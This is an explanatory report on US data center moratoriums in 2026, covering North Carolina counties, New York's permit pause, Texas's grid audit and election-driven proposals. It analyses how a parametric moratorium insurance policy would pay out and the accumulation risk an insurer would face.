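A developer's best protection against a moratorium is usually a vested right to finish the project. States differ on when that right begins. In California, a developer generally must have a building permit and have done substantial work in reliance on it. In Washington State, a complete building permit application is enough. Indiana's 2025 moratorium law protects pending applications.

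North Carolina's statute is fairly generous to developers. Unless there is an imminent threat to public health or safety, a moratorium cannot apply to a project if it has a valid building permit, if the local government has accepted its special use permit application as complete, or if the developer has spent substantial sums in good-faith reliance on an earlier approval.

ECO TIP West argued, among other things, that the October zoning letter was such an approval. The county could reply that a letter confirming the zoning is much less than permission to build, and that the company started spending in 2022, so it can't have spent all $11 million in reliance on a letter from late 2025. On the second point, the company cites other permits obtained over several years in its complaint. The same letter would probably not have been enough in California.

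WilmerHale advises developers to obtain key permits early and keep records of what they spend in reliance on them. A moratorium is less likely to apply to the site of a developer that does this, so the developer may decide it doesn't need the insurance.

### Tahoe-Sierra and the right to compensation

A developer without vested rights can still seek compensation from the government. The Fifth Amendment forbids taking private property for public use without just compensation, and the Supreme Court held in 1987 that this requirement covers temporary takings. If every moratorium counted as a taking, local governments would in effect insure developers against moratoriums.

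The Court rejected that result in *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002). A regional agency had used two successive moratoriums to stop development near Lake Tahoe for about 32 months while it wrote a land-use plan. The landowners argued that they had lost all use of their property during those months and were therefore automatically entitled to compensation. The Court held, by six votes to three, that a court must consider the property over its whole life, including the years after a moratorium ends. The majority also worried that automatic compensation would make ordinary planning too expensive or push officials into hasty decisions.

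Owners can still win under a test from *Penn Central* (1978), which weighs three things:

- the economic impact on the owner
- the owner's reasonable expectations when it invested
- the character of the government's action

Suppose a site is worth $60 million without a moratorium and $54 million with a one-year halt. The $6 million loss is only 10% of the site's value, and courts rarely find a taking for a loss that small. A developer that bought land because the zoning already allowed a data center has a stronger claim on the second factor. A moratorium aimed at a single project would help the owner on the third. Even so, owners win only a small minority of these cases, according to Bommarito.

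The majority in *Tahoe-Sierra* suggested that moratoriums of more than a year might deserve "special skepticism," and local governments seem to have noticed. At a hearing in Clyde, North Carolina, an attorney said that case law and guidance from the state legislature limited moratoriums to about one year.

Developers usually bear the loss from a lawful moratorium of a year or less. An insurance payout is more valuable to them because they can't count on recovering the money from the county.

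### Court challenges in 2026

Developers have had more success arguing that a local government lacked the power to adopt a moratorium or used the wrong procedure. In Hill County, Texas, commissioners voted 3–2 in May for a one-year halt, according to K&L Gates' *Facing a Federal Lawsuit Hill County Repeals Blanket Pause* (2026). Texas counties generally have no zoning authority. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that RCM Hill, a developer with contracts to buy more than 800 acres, sued on May 27 for $100 million. The commissioners soon replaced the moratorium with a development checklist, and the developer dropped its suit in exchange for $100,000 in legal fees. The example policy would have paid nothing because the halt lasted only a few weeks.

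The Logan County board in Illinois approved a 12-month moratorium in May, but the local state's attorney soon declared it invalid, so the developer did not need a court ruling. By early July, Hut 8's $5 billion project was again moving toward a possible vote in August (Olsen, 2026, *Data center moratorium declared invalid*). That moratorium also failed before a 90-day waiting period would have ended.

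Defeating a moratorium in court does not always restart a project. Imperial County, California, adopted an emergency moratorium that affected a proposed 330-megawatt data center. In September, a court found too little evidence of the current and immediate threat that state law requires (Dodd, *Imperial County judge rules on data center freeze*, 2026). But on September 9, a judge had already halted the same developer's project because the county approved a merger of lots without a full environmental review (Bot Mutiny, *Imperial County Judge Halts Proposed AI Data Center, Orders Full Environmental Review*, 2026). An insured developer in that position could lose its claim to a payment when the moratorium fell, even though the site remained idle under a court order that the policy may not cover.

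Some legal challenges to moratoriums fail. A federal judge in Tennessee dismissed a developer's suit partly because it was inconsistent about what kind of property interest the developer had (Law360's *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit*), but left the developer free to file again. The threat of a suit can also prevent a moratorium. Forsyth County, North Carolina, dropped a proposed moratorium in the fall after its attorney raised concerns about legal challenges (Laissle (2026), *Forsyth rejects data center moratorium proposal over legal concerns*).

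These cases lower the chance that a moratorium outlasts the waiting period. A one-year moratorium may last only a month if the county's authority to impose it was doubtful. In Chatham County, however, the developer had a strong enough case to win and still waited well beyond 90 days.

### Why communities want the time

Local officials usually describe a moratorium as a way to write rules before a project makes them irrelevant. Chatham County's *Data Center Moratorium* says the pause gives staff and decision-makers time to study best practices, likely effects and suitable standards before they permit any project. It lists the main concerns as infrastructure, water use, energy demand, noise, and air and water pollution. The board's chair, Amanda Robertson, said the goal was to protect "residents, natural resources, and quality of life."

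The urgency came partly from the zoning code, which allowed "data processing, hosting and related services" by right on heavy industrial land with public water and sewer. A 750-megawatt campus could qualify under that category with just a letter from the planning department. The planning director of Watauga County, also in North Carolina, has compared one megawatt to the demand of about 700 homes. At that rate, the Chatham project would use as much power as roughly 525,000 homes.

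Noise and jobs are also part of the argument, and residents can reasonably ask what they would gain from a very large data center. Its cooling equipment and generators produce a continuous 75 to 85 decibels outside, by Bommarito's figures, while the finished site may employ only 50 to 150 permanent workers.

Writing good rules takes time because the details matter. Durham County's moratorium exempts data centers under 100,000 square feet. Haw River Assembly's *Durham County Passes Data Center Moratorium, Keeps the 100,000 Square Foot Exemption* argues that floor area is a poor measure of a data center's effect on a river. Residents asked the county board to remove the exemption, but the board kept it at the request of a foundation that represents companies in Research Triangle Park. *How to Use Your Community's Data Center Moratorium* (Jackson and Bernard, 2026) lists many other choices that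 a local government could study during a pause. It could regulate how constant a noise is as well as how loud, require money up front for removing an abandoned building, or refuse to sign nondisclosure agreements. It could also negotiate community benefit agreements, contracts in which a developer promises things like local hiring or payments for the power grid.

Advocates disagree more about how long a pause needs to be than about whether to have one. AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums* recommends at least 180 days, so that residents have a real chance to take part. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) argues that a pause works only if officials use it to gather data and bring legislators, companies and residents together.

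### Bargaining with an insured developer

WilmerHale describes moratoriums as a source of leverage for governments, which can use the delay to set the terms of later negotiations. The leverage comes from what the delay costs the developer. Insurance pays part of that cost, so it may weaken the developer's reason to make a deal, which is a form of moral hazard.

The effect could be strong, since the example policy pays $40 million and the earlier illustrative cost was $250,000 a day. Suppose the county offers to exempt the project if the developer pays for a substation and noise barriers, and the offer stays open. The developer can accept now, or wait for the payment and accept on day 91.

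| Day of the offer | Cost of waiting until day 91 | Insurance payment | Gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $22.75 million | $40 million | $17.25 million |
| 30 | $15.25 million | $40 million | $24.75 million |
| 60 | $7.75 million | $40 million | $32.25 million |
| 90 | $0.25 million | $40 million | $39.75 million |

On these figures, the developer gains by waiting even if the county makes its offer on the first day. If the waiting period were 160 days, waiting from day 0 would cost the developer slightly more than the payment, but by day 100 the developer would again gain by waiting, in this case nearly $25 million.

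Paying less than the full loss does not remove the incentive to delay a settlement either. A one-year halt would cost this developer $91.25 million, so it would much prefer no moratorium. But once the halt has begun, the developer compares the payment with the cost of the remaining days. Paying in installments would work better. If the policy paid $150,000 for each day after the 90th, the developer would still lose $100,000 a day and would always save money by settling sooner.

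The same incentive applies to lawsuits. ECO TIP West sued on day 71, but an insured developer in its position might have waited another three weeks. An insurer could require buyers to seek any exemption the law gives them, but the launch reports do not state whether Arbol does. Insurance could also make lawsuits less likely, since a developer that can pay its interest has less need to sue a county for $100 million and more reason to let the county finish its study.

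A failing project is a bigger concern. If a developer's tenant has already left, further delay costs little and a $40 million payout could be the best outcome. The developer could encourage a moratorium without obvious dishonesty by skipping a hearing, refusing to disclose its water use or announcing the largest version of its plans. An insurer would find it hard to prove intent, because developers that want to build sometimes make the same mistakes.

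The developer of a healthy project should usually prefer building it to collecting the insurance payment. If the project's expected profit is $500 million and provoking a moratorium raises the chance of losing it by ten percentage points, the expected cost is $50 million, more than the policy pays. A developer that stops talking to officials also loses influence over the new rules, which WilmerHale thinks may matter more than the pause itself. Moral hazard is therefore probably greatest for troubled projects, whose owners also have the most reason to buy insurance.

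### The two moratoriums under the example policy

Suppose ECO TIP West and EDC Charlotte had each bought the example policy in late 2025, almost a year before Arbol began selling its own.

Both moratoriums would probably be covered actions, because each was a formal, temporary halt on permitting data centers, with a public text and a known date.

It is less clear whether the moratoriums applied to the insured projects. Rowan County's did not apply to EDC Charlotte's land, which the county had exempted before the vote. Chatham County applied its moratorium to ECO TIP West's project, but a judge later exempted the project. If the policy followed the county's enforcement, the moratorium applied to the site from February 11, but if it followed the court's later ruling, the moratorium may never have applied. The policy would also have to specify whether the company could keep a payment it received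 before the ruling.

Chatham County's moratorium would have passed 90 days in mid-May, about three weeks after the company sued. Rowan County's would have passed 90 days in July, but that would not have mattered to EDC Charlotte.

The $40 million would have been a poor match for ECO TIP West's loss. It is more than three times what the company had spent. Duke Energy did not expect to supply power until between 2028 and 2030, so a halt of several months in 2026 might not have delayed the opening. However, the lawyer's October 2025 email mentions a buyer for the land, and the company could have lost that sale because of a moratorium. EDC Charlotte would have paid the premium and received nothing, but it probably lost little from the moratorium.

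## New York's statewide permit pause

On July 14, 2026, New York became the first state to impose a moratorium on large data centers when Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order No. 62. The order pauses some state environmental permits but not local ones. It immediately affected proposals across the state, whereas Chatham County's moratorium stopped one contested project.

### From the bill to the order

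The legislature had acted first, passing the Responsible Data Center Development Act on June 4. The bill would impose a one-year moratorium on state permits for new data centers with peak demand of 20 megawatts or more, according to Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026). It would also set lasting rules requiring developers to pay for benefits to the host community, meet wage and apprenticeship standards, and use American iron and steel, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*.

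Hochul did not sign the bill. Her office called it complex and said it needed more work, according to Kosek and Lee's *New York Imposes One-Year Moratorium On Data Center Construction* (2026). Her staff said an executive order was the fastest route while she kept working with the legislature, Axios reported in *New York offers Democrats a roadmap for data center fight* (2026). The state's grid operator had nearly 12 gigawatts of data center requests in its queue in May. Hochul's office was concerned about a "patchwork" of local moratoriums.

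The order is narrower than the bill. The table is based mainly on DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026).

| | The bill | Executive Order 62 |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest data center affected by the pause | 20 megawatts | 50 megawatts |
| Projects spared | Those already under construction when it takes effect | Those whose state permit application was complete before July 14 |
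| Length | One year | Until the state finishes a study |
| Status in early December 2026 | Passed but unsigned | In force |

The bill could still become law. On December 2 it was on its way to the governor, and residents and environmental advocates wanted her to sign it (Dalban, 2026, *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far*).

### Which permits the order pauses

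The order applies to the Department of Environmental Conservation (DEC), which issues state permits for matters such as wetlands, air emissions and water. DEC must pause any application for a discretionary permit to build or expand a data center that uses, or could use, at least 50 megawatts. A permit is discretionary if officials can refuse it after weighing the project's merits. Developers can still get routine approvals, such as registrations and coverage under existing general permits for water discharges. The order exempts facilities used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care.

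The order counts facilities on the same or adjoining sites together, so a developer can't avoid the threshold by splitting a 90-megawatt campus into two neighboring 45-megawatt buildings. Davis Polk suggests that developers consider shrinking a project below 50 megawatts instead.

The hold covers new applications and any that DEC had not yet found complete when Hochul signed the order. An application is complete when it contains enough information for DEC to begin formal review. For a project likely to have significant environmental effects, that normally requires a draft environmental impact statement that the lead agency has accepted as adequate. A large data center's application can therefore remain incomplete for many months after the developer has filed every form. Because the cutoff depends on this step, a developer that has spent $50 million may have to wait while another that has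 spent $5 million goes ahead.

DEC can also require applicants to state in writing whether their project is a data center, and can treat the application as incomplete until they answer. Kosek and Lee think this makes the order broader than its text first suggests, since a developer can't avoid the pause by leaving the words "data center" out of its application.

It is still unclear whether the order covers some projects. In July, the owner of a bitcoin mine on Seneca Lake renamed itself Vulcan Infrastructure and Power and announced plans to develop the site as a data center. The mine had a capacity of 107 megawatts, and the company wanted another 200 from the grid. DEC would not say whether the order applied, only that it had received no new application about the change of use (Misdary 2026, *Upstate NY crypto mine seeks to become data center*). An insurer covering that site would not have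 known whether the waiting period had begun.

### How the pause ends

The pause lasts until the Department of Public Service, which oversees the state's utilities, submits a final generic environmental impact statement and its findings. A generic statement examines a class of projects instead of one site. This one must cover energy demand, water, air quality, noise and the effects on disadvantaged communities. The department must take public comments and hold a hearing before finishing it.

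Hochul's office said the pause would last up to one year, and most headlines repeated that figure. But the order sets no such limit, as Jones Day's *New York Enacts First Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026) points out. Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) also finds no fixed deadline, and Davis Polk tells clients that incomplete applications are on hold "for an indefinite period." Kosek and Lee disagree in one passage, where they say the department has 12 months to finish the study, but they also call the one-year figure a target. They may have been thinking of the separate 12-month deadline that the order sets for a DEC report on water withdrawals.

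The order sets dates for related work on connecting data centers to the grid. The Department of Public Service must hold a technical conference by the end of December 2026 and publish a white paper by February 12, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026). Neither event ends the pause, but the schedule makes an early end look unlikely.

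The order had been in force for more than 90 days by October 13. A longer waiting period would probably not have protected an insurer, since even a 180-day period would end on January 10, 2027. A court could end the pause sooner. Davis Wright Tremaine lists whether the governor has the authority to suspend permit processing among the unsettled legal questions.

### The project reported as an exception

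On December 4, the trade publication Compute Forecast reported in *New York Banned Data Centers—Except This Massive Project* that a 500-megawatt project proposed by Stream Data Centers had escaped the pause. Stream plans a $19 billion complex of 2.2 million square feet in the Science and Technology Advanced Manufacturing Park (STAMP), an industrial park in Genesee County next to the Tonawanda Seneca Nation's territory.

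Most of the other evidence suggests the order does apply to Stream. On the day Hochul signed it, a group allied with the Nation said the order paused Stream's permits because DEC had not yet deemed the application complete (Orleans Hub's *Allies of the Tonawanda Seneca respond to NY moratorium on data centers* (2026)). The group opposes the project, but it was still asking for more, so it had little reason to overstate what the order achieved. The day before the signing, more than 30 state legislators and several organizations urged DEC to hold any permit approvals for the site, according to WXXI News' *Hochul order puts large data centers on hold in NY* (2026). In November the Nation said opponents had delayed the project and there had been no votes in its favor (Global Justice Ecology Project (2026), in *Stop the STAMP Data Center on Seneca Land*).

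No public source appears to show that the state granted Stream an exemption. The project seems to be "going ahead" only in that the order doesn't affect local approvals or private deals. Just before the moratorium, the hydrogen company Plug Power announced a $142 million sale of land at STAMP to Stream. Its chief executive said the sale would proceed, with a final closing deadline in March (Ashley (2026), in *Plug Power announces land sale to Stream Data Centers*). Stream therefore has several months to see what the state does before the deadline.

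Elsewhere in the state, a town board voted 3–2 in September to clear the path for a 635-megawatt data center in Massena, near the St. Lawrence River, according to New York Almanack's *Officials Clear Path for Controversial Massena Data Center* (2026). A developer can win local approval during the pause and still be unable to build without a state permit.

Stream's project also had problems long before the order. The Nation and the Sierra Club sued in July 2025 over the county development agency's approvals for an earlier version, and the agency withdrew those approvals that September. Stream then proposed a complex more than twice as large. According to the allied group, DEC had asked the agency for a study of data centers' effects at STAMP at least six months before the order, and the agency had refused. If the application would have been incomplete throughout the autumn anyway, the order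 may have delayed the project very little so far. A parametric policy could still have paid the full $40 million.

### What a year's delay might cost

Developers and lenders have published few figures for the cost of New York's pause, and none appears to have put a dollar amount on the delay to a particular project. Getlen (2026), in *New York's Temporary Data Center Moratorium May Mean Permanent Losses*, wrote that a 12-month delay "can feel like a financial eternity" given how long data centers take to build and how much energy they need.

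If a developer borrowed $142 million, the price of the land sold at STAMP, at 8% interest, a rate invented for illustration, it would owe about $11.4 million a year, or $31,000 a day. That is roughly an eighth of the $250,000 a day assumed for the example policy, which included idle contractors and lost rent. A project still waiting for its permits may have neither. The developer would have lost about $2.8 million in land interest alone by day 91, and the $40 million payment would cover three and a half years of interest.

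The loss would be much larger if a tenant left for another state or the project lost its place in the queue for power. These losses are hard to estimate in advance, and a developer may not want to tell its lenders or competitors how close it is to losing a tenant.

New rules could also cost more than the delay. Hochul wants to repeal sales tax exemptions for very large data centers. Stream is seeking about $1.43 billion in such exemptions, half from the state and half from local governments, according to Orleans Hub's *NY puts one-year moratorium on large-scale data centers* (2026). The state half is worth nearly eight times the $91.25 million that a year's delay costs in the example. Under the order, regulators must also consider making data centers help pay for the grid and contribute to an insurance pool. The pool would cover the cost of power equipment that a utility builds for a data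 center that later closes or never opens. A policy that insures only against a moratorium would pay for none of these costs.

This order threatens lenders less than a halt halfway through construction would. As Pape (2026) points out in *New York's data center freeze misses the credit markets*, it doesn't affect the loans and bonds that already finance data centers. Few projects in New York had reached the stage at which a developer draws on a large construction loan. Bisnow's *Data Center Moratorium On Gov. Hochul's Desk* reported 12,670 megawatts of new demand, nearly all of it from projects still seeking approval, with one project under construction. If a hyperscaler moves its plans from New York to Ohio, a bank may finance the Ohio site instead, but the New York developer still owns the land at the original site.

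### A permit pause and a construction halt

Lawyers and journalists described the order in different ways. The Associated Press reported, in a story ABC11 ran as *New York won't build big data centers for a year* (2026), that no large data centers could be built in the state for up to a year. Thompson Hine, in *New York Hits Pause on Hyperscale Data Centers*, called the order a moratorium on "the construction of new hyperscale data centers," but Davis Wright Tremaine warned that it is "not a blanket prohibition on new data center construction."

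Davis Wright Tremaine's description fits the pause's terms better. A developer that already has its permits can keep building, and one that needs no discretionary permit from DEC can start a new project. But for a developer that needs a wetlands permit before clearing land, the pause is effectively a ban.

County moratoriums also work mainly by withholding permits, so a policy that excluded every permit pause would cover very few moratoriums. But a county that refuses all zoning and building approvals usually leaves a new project with no lawful way to proceed. New York's order withholds one agency's permits, which only some projects need.

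A narrowly worded policy would cover only a government order that prohibits construction, while a broader one would also cover an order that suspends a permit the insured project needs before work can begin. Bloomberg's summary of Arbol's policy refers to moratoriums that stop construction, which could describe either kind of policy.

If the wording were unclear, a court might favor the buyer, because American courts often read ambiguous insurance policies against the insurer that wrote them. They do so less readily when a large company and its broker negotiated the text. A developer would still prefer a clear policy to a lawsuit, especially if it needed the payout to pay interest.

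### Three insured sites

Three imaginary 100-megawatt projects in New York each have the example policy from March 2026. The dates are hypothetical because Arbol was not yet selling the insurance.

The first developer had applied for a wetlands permit, and DEC found the application complete in June. The order doesn't apply to this project, so it hardly matters whether the order is a covered action. DEC can continue its review and could still refuse the permit or take a long time to decide, but neither outcome would trigger the policy. The developer would have to be careful about changing its plans, since a larger building might require a new application, which DEC would put on hold.

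The second developer had applied for the same permit, but its application was incomplete on July 14, so the order applies to its project unless it can establish vested rights. Because the 90-day waiting period has passed, payment depends on the policy's wording. The developer receives nothing under the narrow wording, because no government has prohibited construction, and $40 million on October 13 under the broad wording. That payment could far exceed the developer's loss if it would have needed until November to complete its application anyway, or fall short of the loss if its tenant has left.

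The third developer was already building and had all its state permits, so work continues and the policy doesn't pay. The developer still faces some risk because the order has no general exemption for projects under construction. Kosek and Lee see nothing in the text that extends the pause to permit renewals for ongoing work, but they warn that DEC may interpret the order more broadly. If the developer needed a new discretionary air permit for a second building's backup generators, DEC would have to hold that application while work on the first building continued. The policy would need to specify whether stopping half a campus triggers a payout.

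| Project on July 14 | Narrow wording | Broad wording |
|---|---|---|
| Application complete | $0 | $0 |
| Application incomplete | $0 | $40 million |
| Under construction with all permits | $0 | $0 |
| Under construction, second building needs a new permit | $0 | Depends on how the policy treats a partial halt |

Under the narrow wording, the country's first statewide moratorium would not have triggered a payment for any of these sites. The second site would have had a full claim under the broad wording. Bisnow's figures suggest that most New York projects were at a similarly early stage, so the number of claims could have been large, although not all of those projects had applied to DEC or would need a discretionary permit from it.

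A statewide order also makes those claims fall due together. An insurer that had sold the broad version to ten developers like the second one would have owed $400 million on a single day, after collecting $17.3 million at the earlier example premium of $1.73 million each. Selling in ten different counties would not have spread the risk, because the order applied to the whole state.

### Why New York developers could not buy cover in October

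The order had been in force for 98 days when Arbol launched its policy on October 20. Arbol excludes places with an active moratorium, so a developer planning a data center of 50 megawatts or more in New York almost certainly could not have bought cover.

The price would have made little sense anyway. Suppose a developer whose application was on hold had bought the broad version that day, with the waiting period starting at purchase. The ninety-first day would be January 19, 2027, more than three weeks before the regulators' white paper is due. If the pause had a 95% chance of lasting that long, the expected payout would be $38 million. With the same multiple of 1.8, the premium would be $68.4 million for a $40 million payout.

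An insurer that refused to sell in New York because of the order would also be treating the permit pause as a moratorium. It could still define the term differently for sales and for claims, but a developer that had bought cover earlier could reasonably object if the insurer then said the pause was not a moratorium.

The order doesn't apply to a 30-megawatt data center, but the bill would if Hochul signed it. It is unclear whether Arbol would consider such a site or treats the whole state as closed. An insurer quoting for one in early December would have had to estimate how likely Hochul was to sign the bill, which both houses had already passed.

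## Texas and the November 2026 elections

Texas paused approvals for new data centers on August 3, 2026, less than three weeks after New York's order. An insurer has more at stake in Texas, which has the most planned projects of any state. *New Poll Shows Majority of Texans Oppose Data Center Construction* (Cobler, 2026) cites a Texas Tribune count of 248 planned projects, about half of them outside any city. Texas counties have little power over land use, as a developer's lawsuit over Hill County's moratorium showed. But the state can halt all of those sites at once, a risk that an insurer may miss if it studies only local boards.

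### What Abbott ordered

Sources differ on whether Texas adopted a moratorium on August 3 or only proposed one. That day, Governor Greg Abbott wrote to the Public Utility Commission, which regulates electricity, and to the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid. He told them to audit every data center seeking a grid connection before any project moved forward. At the time, ERCOT had requests for more than 474 gigawatts, over five times the state's record peak demand, according to *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (Office of the Texas Governor, 2026).

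The pause took effect at once. ERCOT announced on August 3 that it would miss an August 7 deadline for a step in "Batch Zero", its combined study of large projects already in the queue, according to the law firm client alert *Texas Gov. Abbott Directs Data Center Audit* (Thornton and Warner, 2026). Beveridge & Diamond's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers* cites the Texas moratorium as an example of states "considering temporary data center bans or drafting proposals." This is probably loose phrasing, though the legislature had passed nothing, and alerts like this may be why some people think Texas had only proposed a moratorium.

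Abbott's order was still much narrower than a halt on construction, as Jones Day's *Texas Pauses Data Center Approvals for Statewide Audit, Stops Short of Ban* (2026) indicates. The order stopped new grid connections but did not affect operating data centers. Developers with their own gas turbines could presumably keep building, as could those in El Paso, which is outside ERCOT's grid. The order had no end date, and Jones Day could not tell whether a project could proceed after passing its own audit or had to wait until all the other audits were finished.

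On September 21, Abbott extended the pause to environmental permits. He told the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality not to issue data center projects air pollution permits, or the stormwater permits that construction sites need, until the projects had completed the ERCOT audit and another by the state's water agency. This came closer to stopping construction, but the commission did not fully enforce it at first. Two advocacy groups found 35 permitting actions in the following weeks, according to Baddour (2026) in *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds*. The commission then suspended the permits it had issued during the pause and shut down its automatic filing system, according to Sundeen (2026) in *Despite Abbott moratorium, Texas kept on issuing data center permits*.

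Abbott lost the election on November 3 to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat. Ten days later his office told the environmental commission that ERCOT had finished gathering information, and by November 16 the commission was issuing permits again (Mesa (2026), in *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win*). It is less clear when ERCOT resumed approving connections. If the grid pause also ended on November 13, the example policy, with its 90-day waiting period, would give these results:

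| Halt and starting date | Length | Past 90 days? |
|---|---|---|
| Grid connections, from Abbott's letter of August 3 | 102 days | Yes |
| Grid connections, from the August 20 utility commission meeting | 85 days | No |
| Environmental permits, from September 21 | 53 days | No |

August 20 is the day ERCOT planned to ask the utility commission for permission to miss its deadlines. An insurer could argue that Abbott's letter was only a request until the commission acted on it. If accepted, that argument alone would save the insurer $40 million per policy. The insurer could also argue that a pause on grid connections isn't a halt on construction, and if that were accepted, it would owe nothing in any of the three rows.

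### Hinojosa's proposal

Hinojosa had called in July for a pause on new data center approvals, and she campaigned on an "immediate moratorium." Bickerton (2026), in *Texas hits brakes on data centers*, quotes her as saying that it would apply to "any new permits" until the legislature passed laws to protect residents. She wants those laws to:

- end subsidies for data center companies and bar them from using nondisclosure agreements
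- require proof that households won't pay more for electricity or water
- make water contracts unenforceable if they threaten a community's supply
- require skilled, licensed union labor
- give residents a say in whether and how data centers come to their communities

Projects already under construction would be exempt, according to a CNBC report cited in EconoTimes' *Nomura Sees Greater Permitting Risk for Data Center Projects Planned for 2028* (2026). Hinojosa's team has not published a draft order defining "under construction," so a developer that has cleared its land but still needs an air permit for its generators might or might not be exempt.

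In early December the proposal was still a campaign promise, because Hinojosa does not take office until January. Focal News' *Texas Resumes Data Center Permits After Abbott's Pause* (2026) reported that she had pledged to reinstate a moratorium when she takes office, and that the state had meanwhile approved a major permit for SpaceX. Other developers have about two months to get permits before then.

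Hinojosa could try to issue instructions by letter, as Abbott did. But Abbott appointed the commissioners who carried out his instructions, and a Texas governor can't easily remove a predecessor's appointees before their terms end. They might comply more slowly with Hinojosa's, or ask for a law first.

If they did comply, the moratorium would probably outlast a 90-day waiting period. The legislature convenes on January 12, 2027, for a regular session that can last until May 31. A moratorium that began on January 19, the expected inauguration day, would reach its ninety-first day on April 20. Texas lawmakers tend to pass most of their bills late in the session. If they passed nothing, the next regular session would not begin until 2029, although the governor can call special sessions.

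Arbol does not sell policies where a moratorium is active. The Texas permit pause is over, so that rule may no longer prevent it from selling there. But if a new moratorium had a 50% chance of triggering the example policy, the earlier pricing method would give a premium of $36 million for a $40 million payout.

### The local ballot measures

Voters in ten states also decided 41 local measures on data centers on November 3, and they favored limits in 40 of them. *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures* (Bonatesta, 2026) identifies the exception as Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments. Of the other 40 measures, voters approved 27 that limited data centers or expressed opposition to them. They presumably rejected the remaining 13 because those measures would have helped data centers.

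Ohio had 21 of the 41 measures. According to Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, Illinois had seven, and all went against data centers, though some were advisory questions.

Counts of outright bans vary. Bonatesta found five full bans, three in Ohio, and 12 partial ones. Trapnell lists five Ohio communities that approved outright bans and four more that banned data centers using over 25 megawatts. Bloomberg Economics counted 46 measures that had passed or were on track to pass, including at least 17 bans on large data centers. That 17 may be the sum of Bonatesta's full and partial bans.

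Few of these results clearly meet Arbol's trigger. A permanent ban may not count as a moratorium, an advisory vote doesn't block construction, and a tax or noise limit only makes a project more expensive. Insurers can also avoid ballot measures more easily than a sudden county board vote, because officials publish the question and date well in advance.

The votes are more useful as evidence of what state politicians may do next. *Data Center Restrictions Make the Ballot in Dozens of US Cities* (Thornton, 2026), published before the election, reports a September Quinnipiac poll in which 72% of voters said they would oppose a data center in their community, up from 65% in March. Trapnell cites an October poll in which 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new construction. These polls give politicians a reason to propose a statewide pause even if no county has asked for one.

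### How Bloomberg reached 40%

Stock and Thornton used data from the market intelligence company Cleanview to calculate that about 40% of pending US data center capacity is in states whose newly elected governors have promised to stop or pause construction. The winners in Ohio, Georgia, Michigan, New Mexico and Texas had promised new halts, and those in New York and Oregon had promised to extend existing ones. Candidates with similar promises were leading in Alaska and Kansas, but those races were still undecided.

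Texas probably accounts for most of the 40%. Bickerton cites a CNN report that a quarter of the country's planned AI building is there. If the two figures measure roughly the same thing, Texas makes up about 25 of the 40 percentage points, and the total would fall to about 15% if Hinojosa dropped her plan.

The figure treats a campaign promise as equal to an order and appears to include all the pending capacity in each state, even projects that an order would exempt, so it is not the chance that a given project will face a halt. If half of the affected capacity is in states whose governors keep their promises, and half of that capacity has no exemption, a moratorium would apply to about 10% of the national total. Both fractions are invented, but the result is more than three times the 3% assumed in the earlier pricing example.

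Pending capacity is also an unreliable measure of what developers will build, because they often request power at several sites before choosing one. Requests in Texas alone totaled five times the state's record demand. The number of insurable sites would matter more to Arbol, since a fixed payment doesn't depend on how many megawatts a project would use.

### Projects planned for 2027 and 2028

In a note the day after the election, the investment bank Nomura said the 2027 buildout should be less affected in the near term because much of it was already under construction. It considered projects planned for 2028 more exposed to approval delays, and expected tighter rules to slow AI investment more from then on.

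Nomura's reasoning fits the cases so far. New York's order exempts developers that already have their permits, and Hinojosa's proposal would reportedly exempt projects under construction. A data center due to open in 2028 may still need its main permits in 2027, when the new governors take office.

A developer planning for 2028 could lose less from a moratorium than one halted in the middle of construction in 2027. The 2028 developer may have paid for little more than land and engineering, while the other would have contractors on site and a large loan. A fixed payment of $40 million could exceed the 2028 developer's losses but fail to cover those of the developer already building. The 2028 developer is also more likely to want the insurance, so Arbol could end up with a group of customers who are all waiting for permits in the same year.

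### A federal moratorium

On March 25, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, which would halt construction of new data centers nationwide until Congress passes a law protecting the public from the dangers of AI. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced an identical bill in the House on June 24, as WilmerHale reported. Legislators in six states had introduced ten similar bills by late July.

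The federal bills look unlikely to pass soon. They lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Democrats will control the new Congress, but a bill would also need the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house.

The bill is nevertheless the worst case for an insurer. It would stop construction itself, which would trigger even a narrowly worded policy, and because it has no end date, it would not expire during a waiting period. Every insured site without an exemption could produce a claim on the same day. An insurer could exclude federal action from its policies, but it is unclear from the launch reports whether Arbol does.

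### Accumulation in a book of 20 policies

Accumulation, or many claims at once from a single cause, can ruin an insurer that has priced every policy correctly.

Suppose an insurer has sold 20 of the example policies, each with a 5% chance of paying out in a given year. These figures are invented. On average, one policy pays out each year, which costs the insurer $40 million. At the earlier multiple of 1.8, the insurer collects $72 million in premiums.

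If the 20 chances are independent, like those of 20 unrelated county boards, the probability that exactly *k* policies pay is:

C(20, *k*) × 0.05^*k* × 0.95^(20 − *k*)

C(20, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* policies out of 20. Adding up the results for five or more claims gives about 0.3%, or roughly one year in 380.

Now suppose that one year in ten brings a political wave in which each policy has a 41% chance of paying. In the other nine years the chance is only 1%. The average is the same as before:

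0.1 × 41% + 0.9 × 1% = 5%

But a wave year now produces 8.2 claims on average, and five or more policies pay in about 9.6% of all years.

| | Independent chances | One wave year in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of claims a year | 1 | 1 |
| Years with no claims | 36% | 74% |
| Years with five or more claims | 0.3% | 9.6% |
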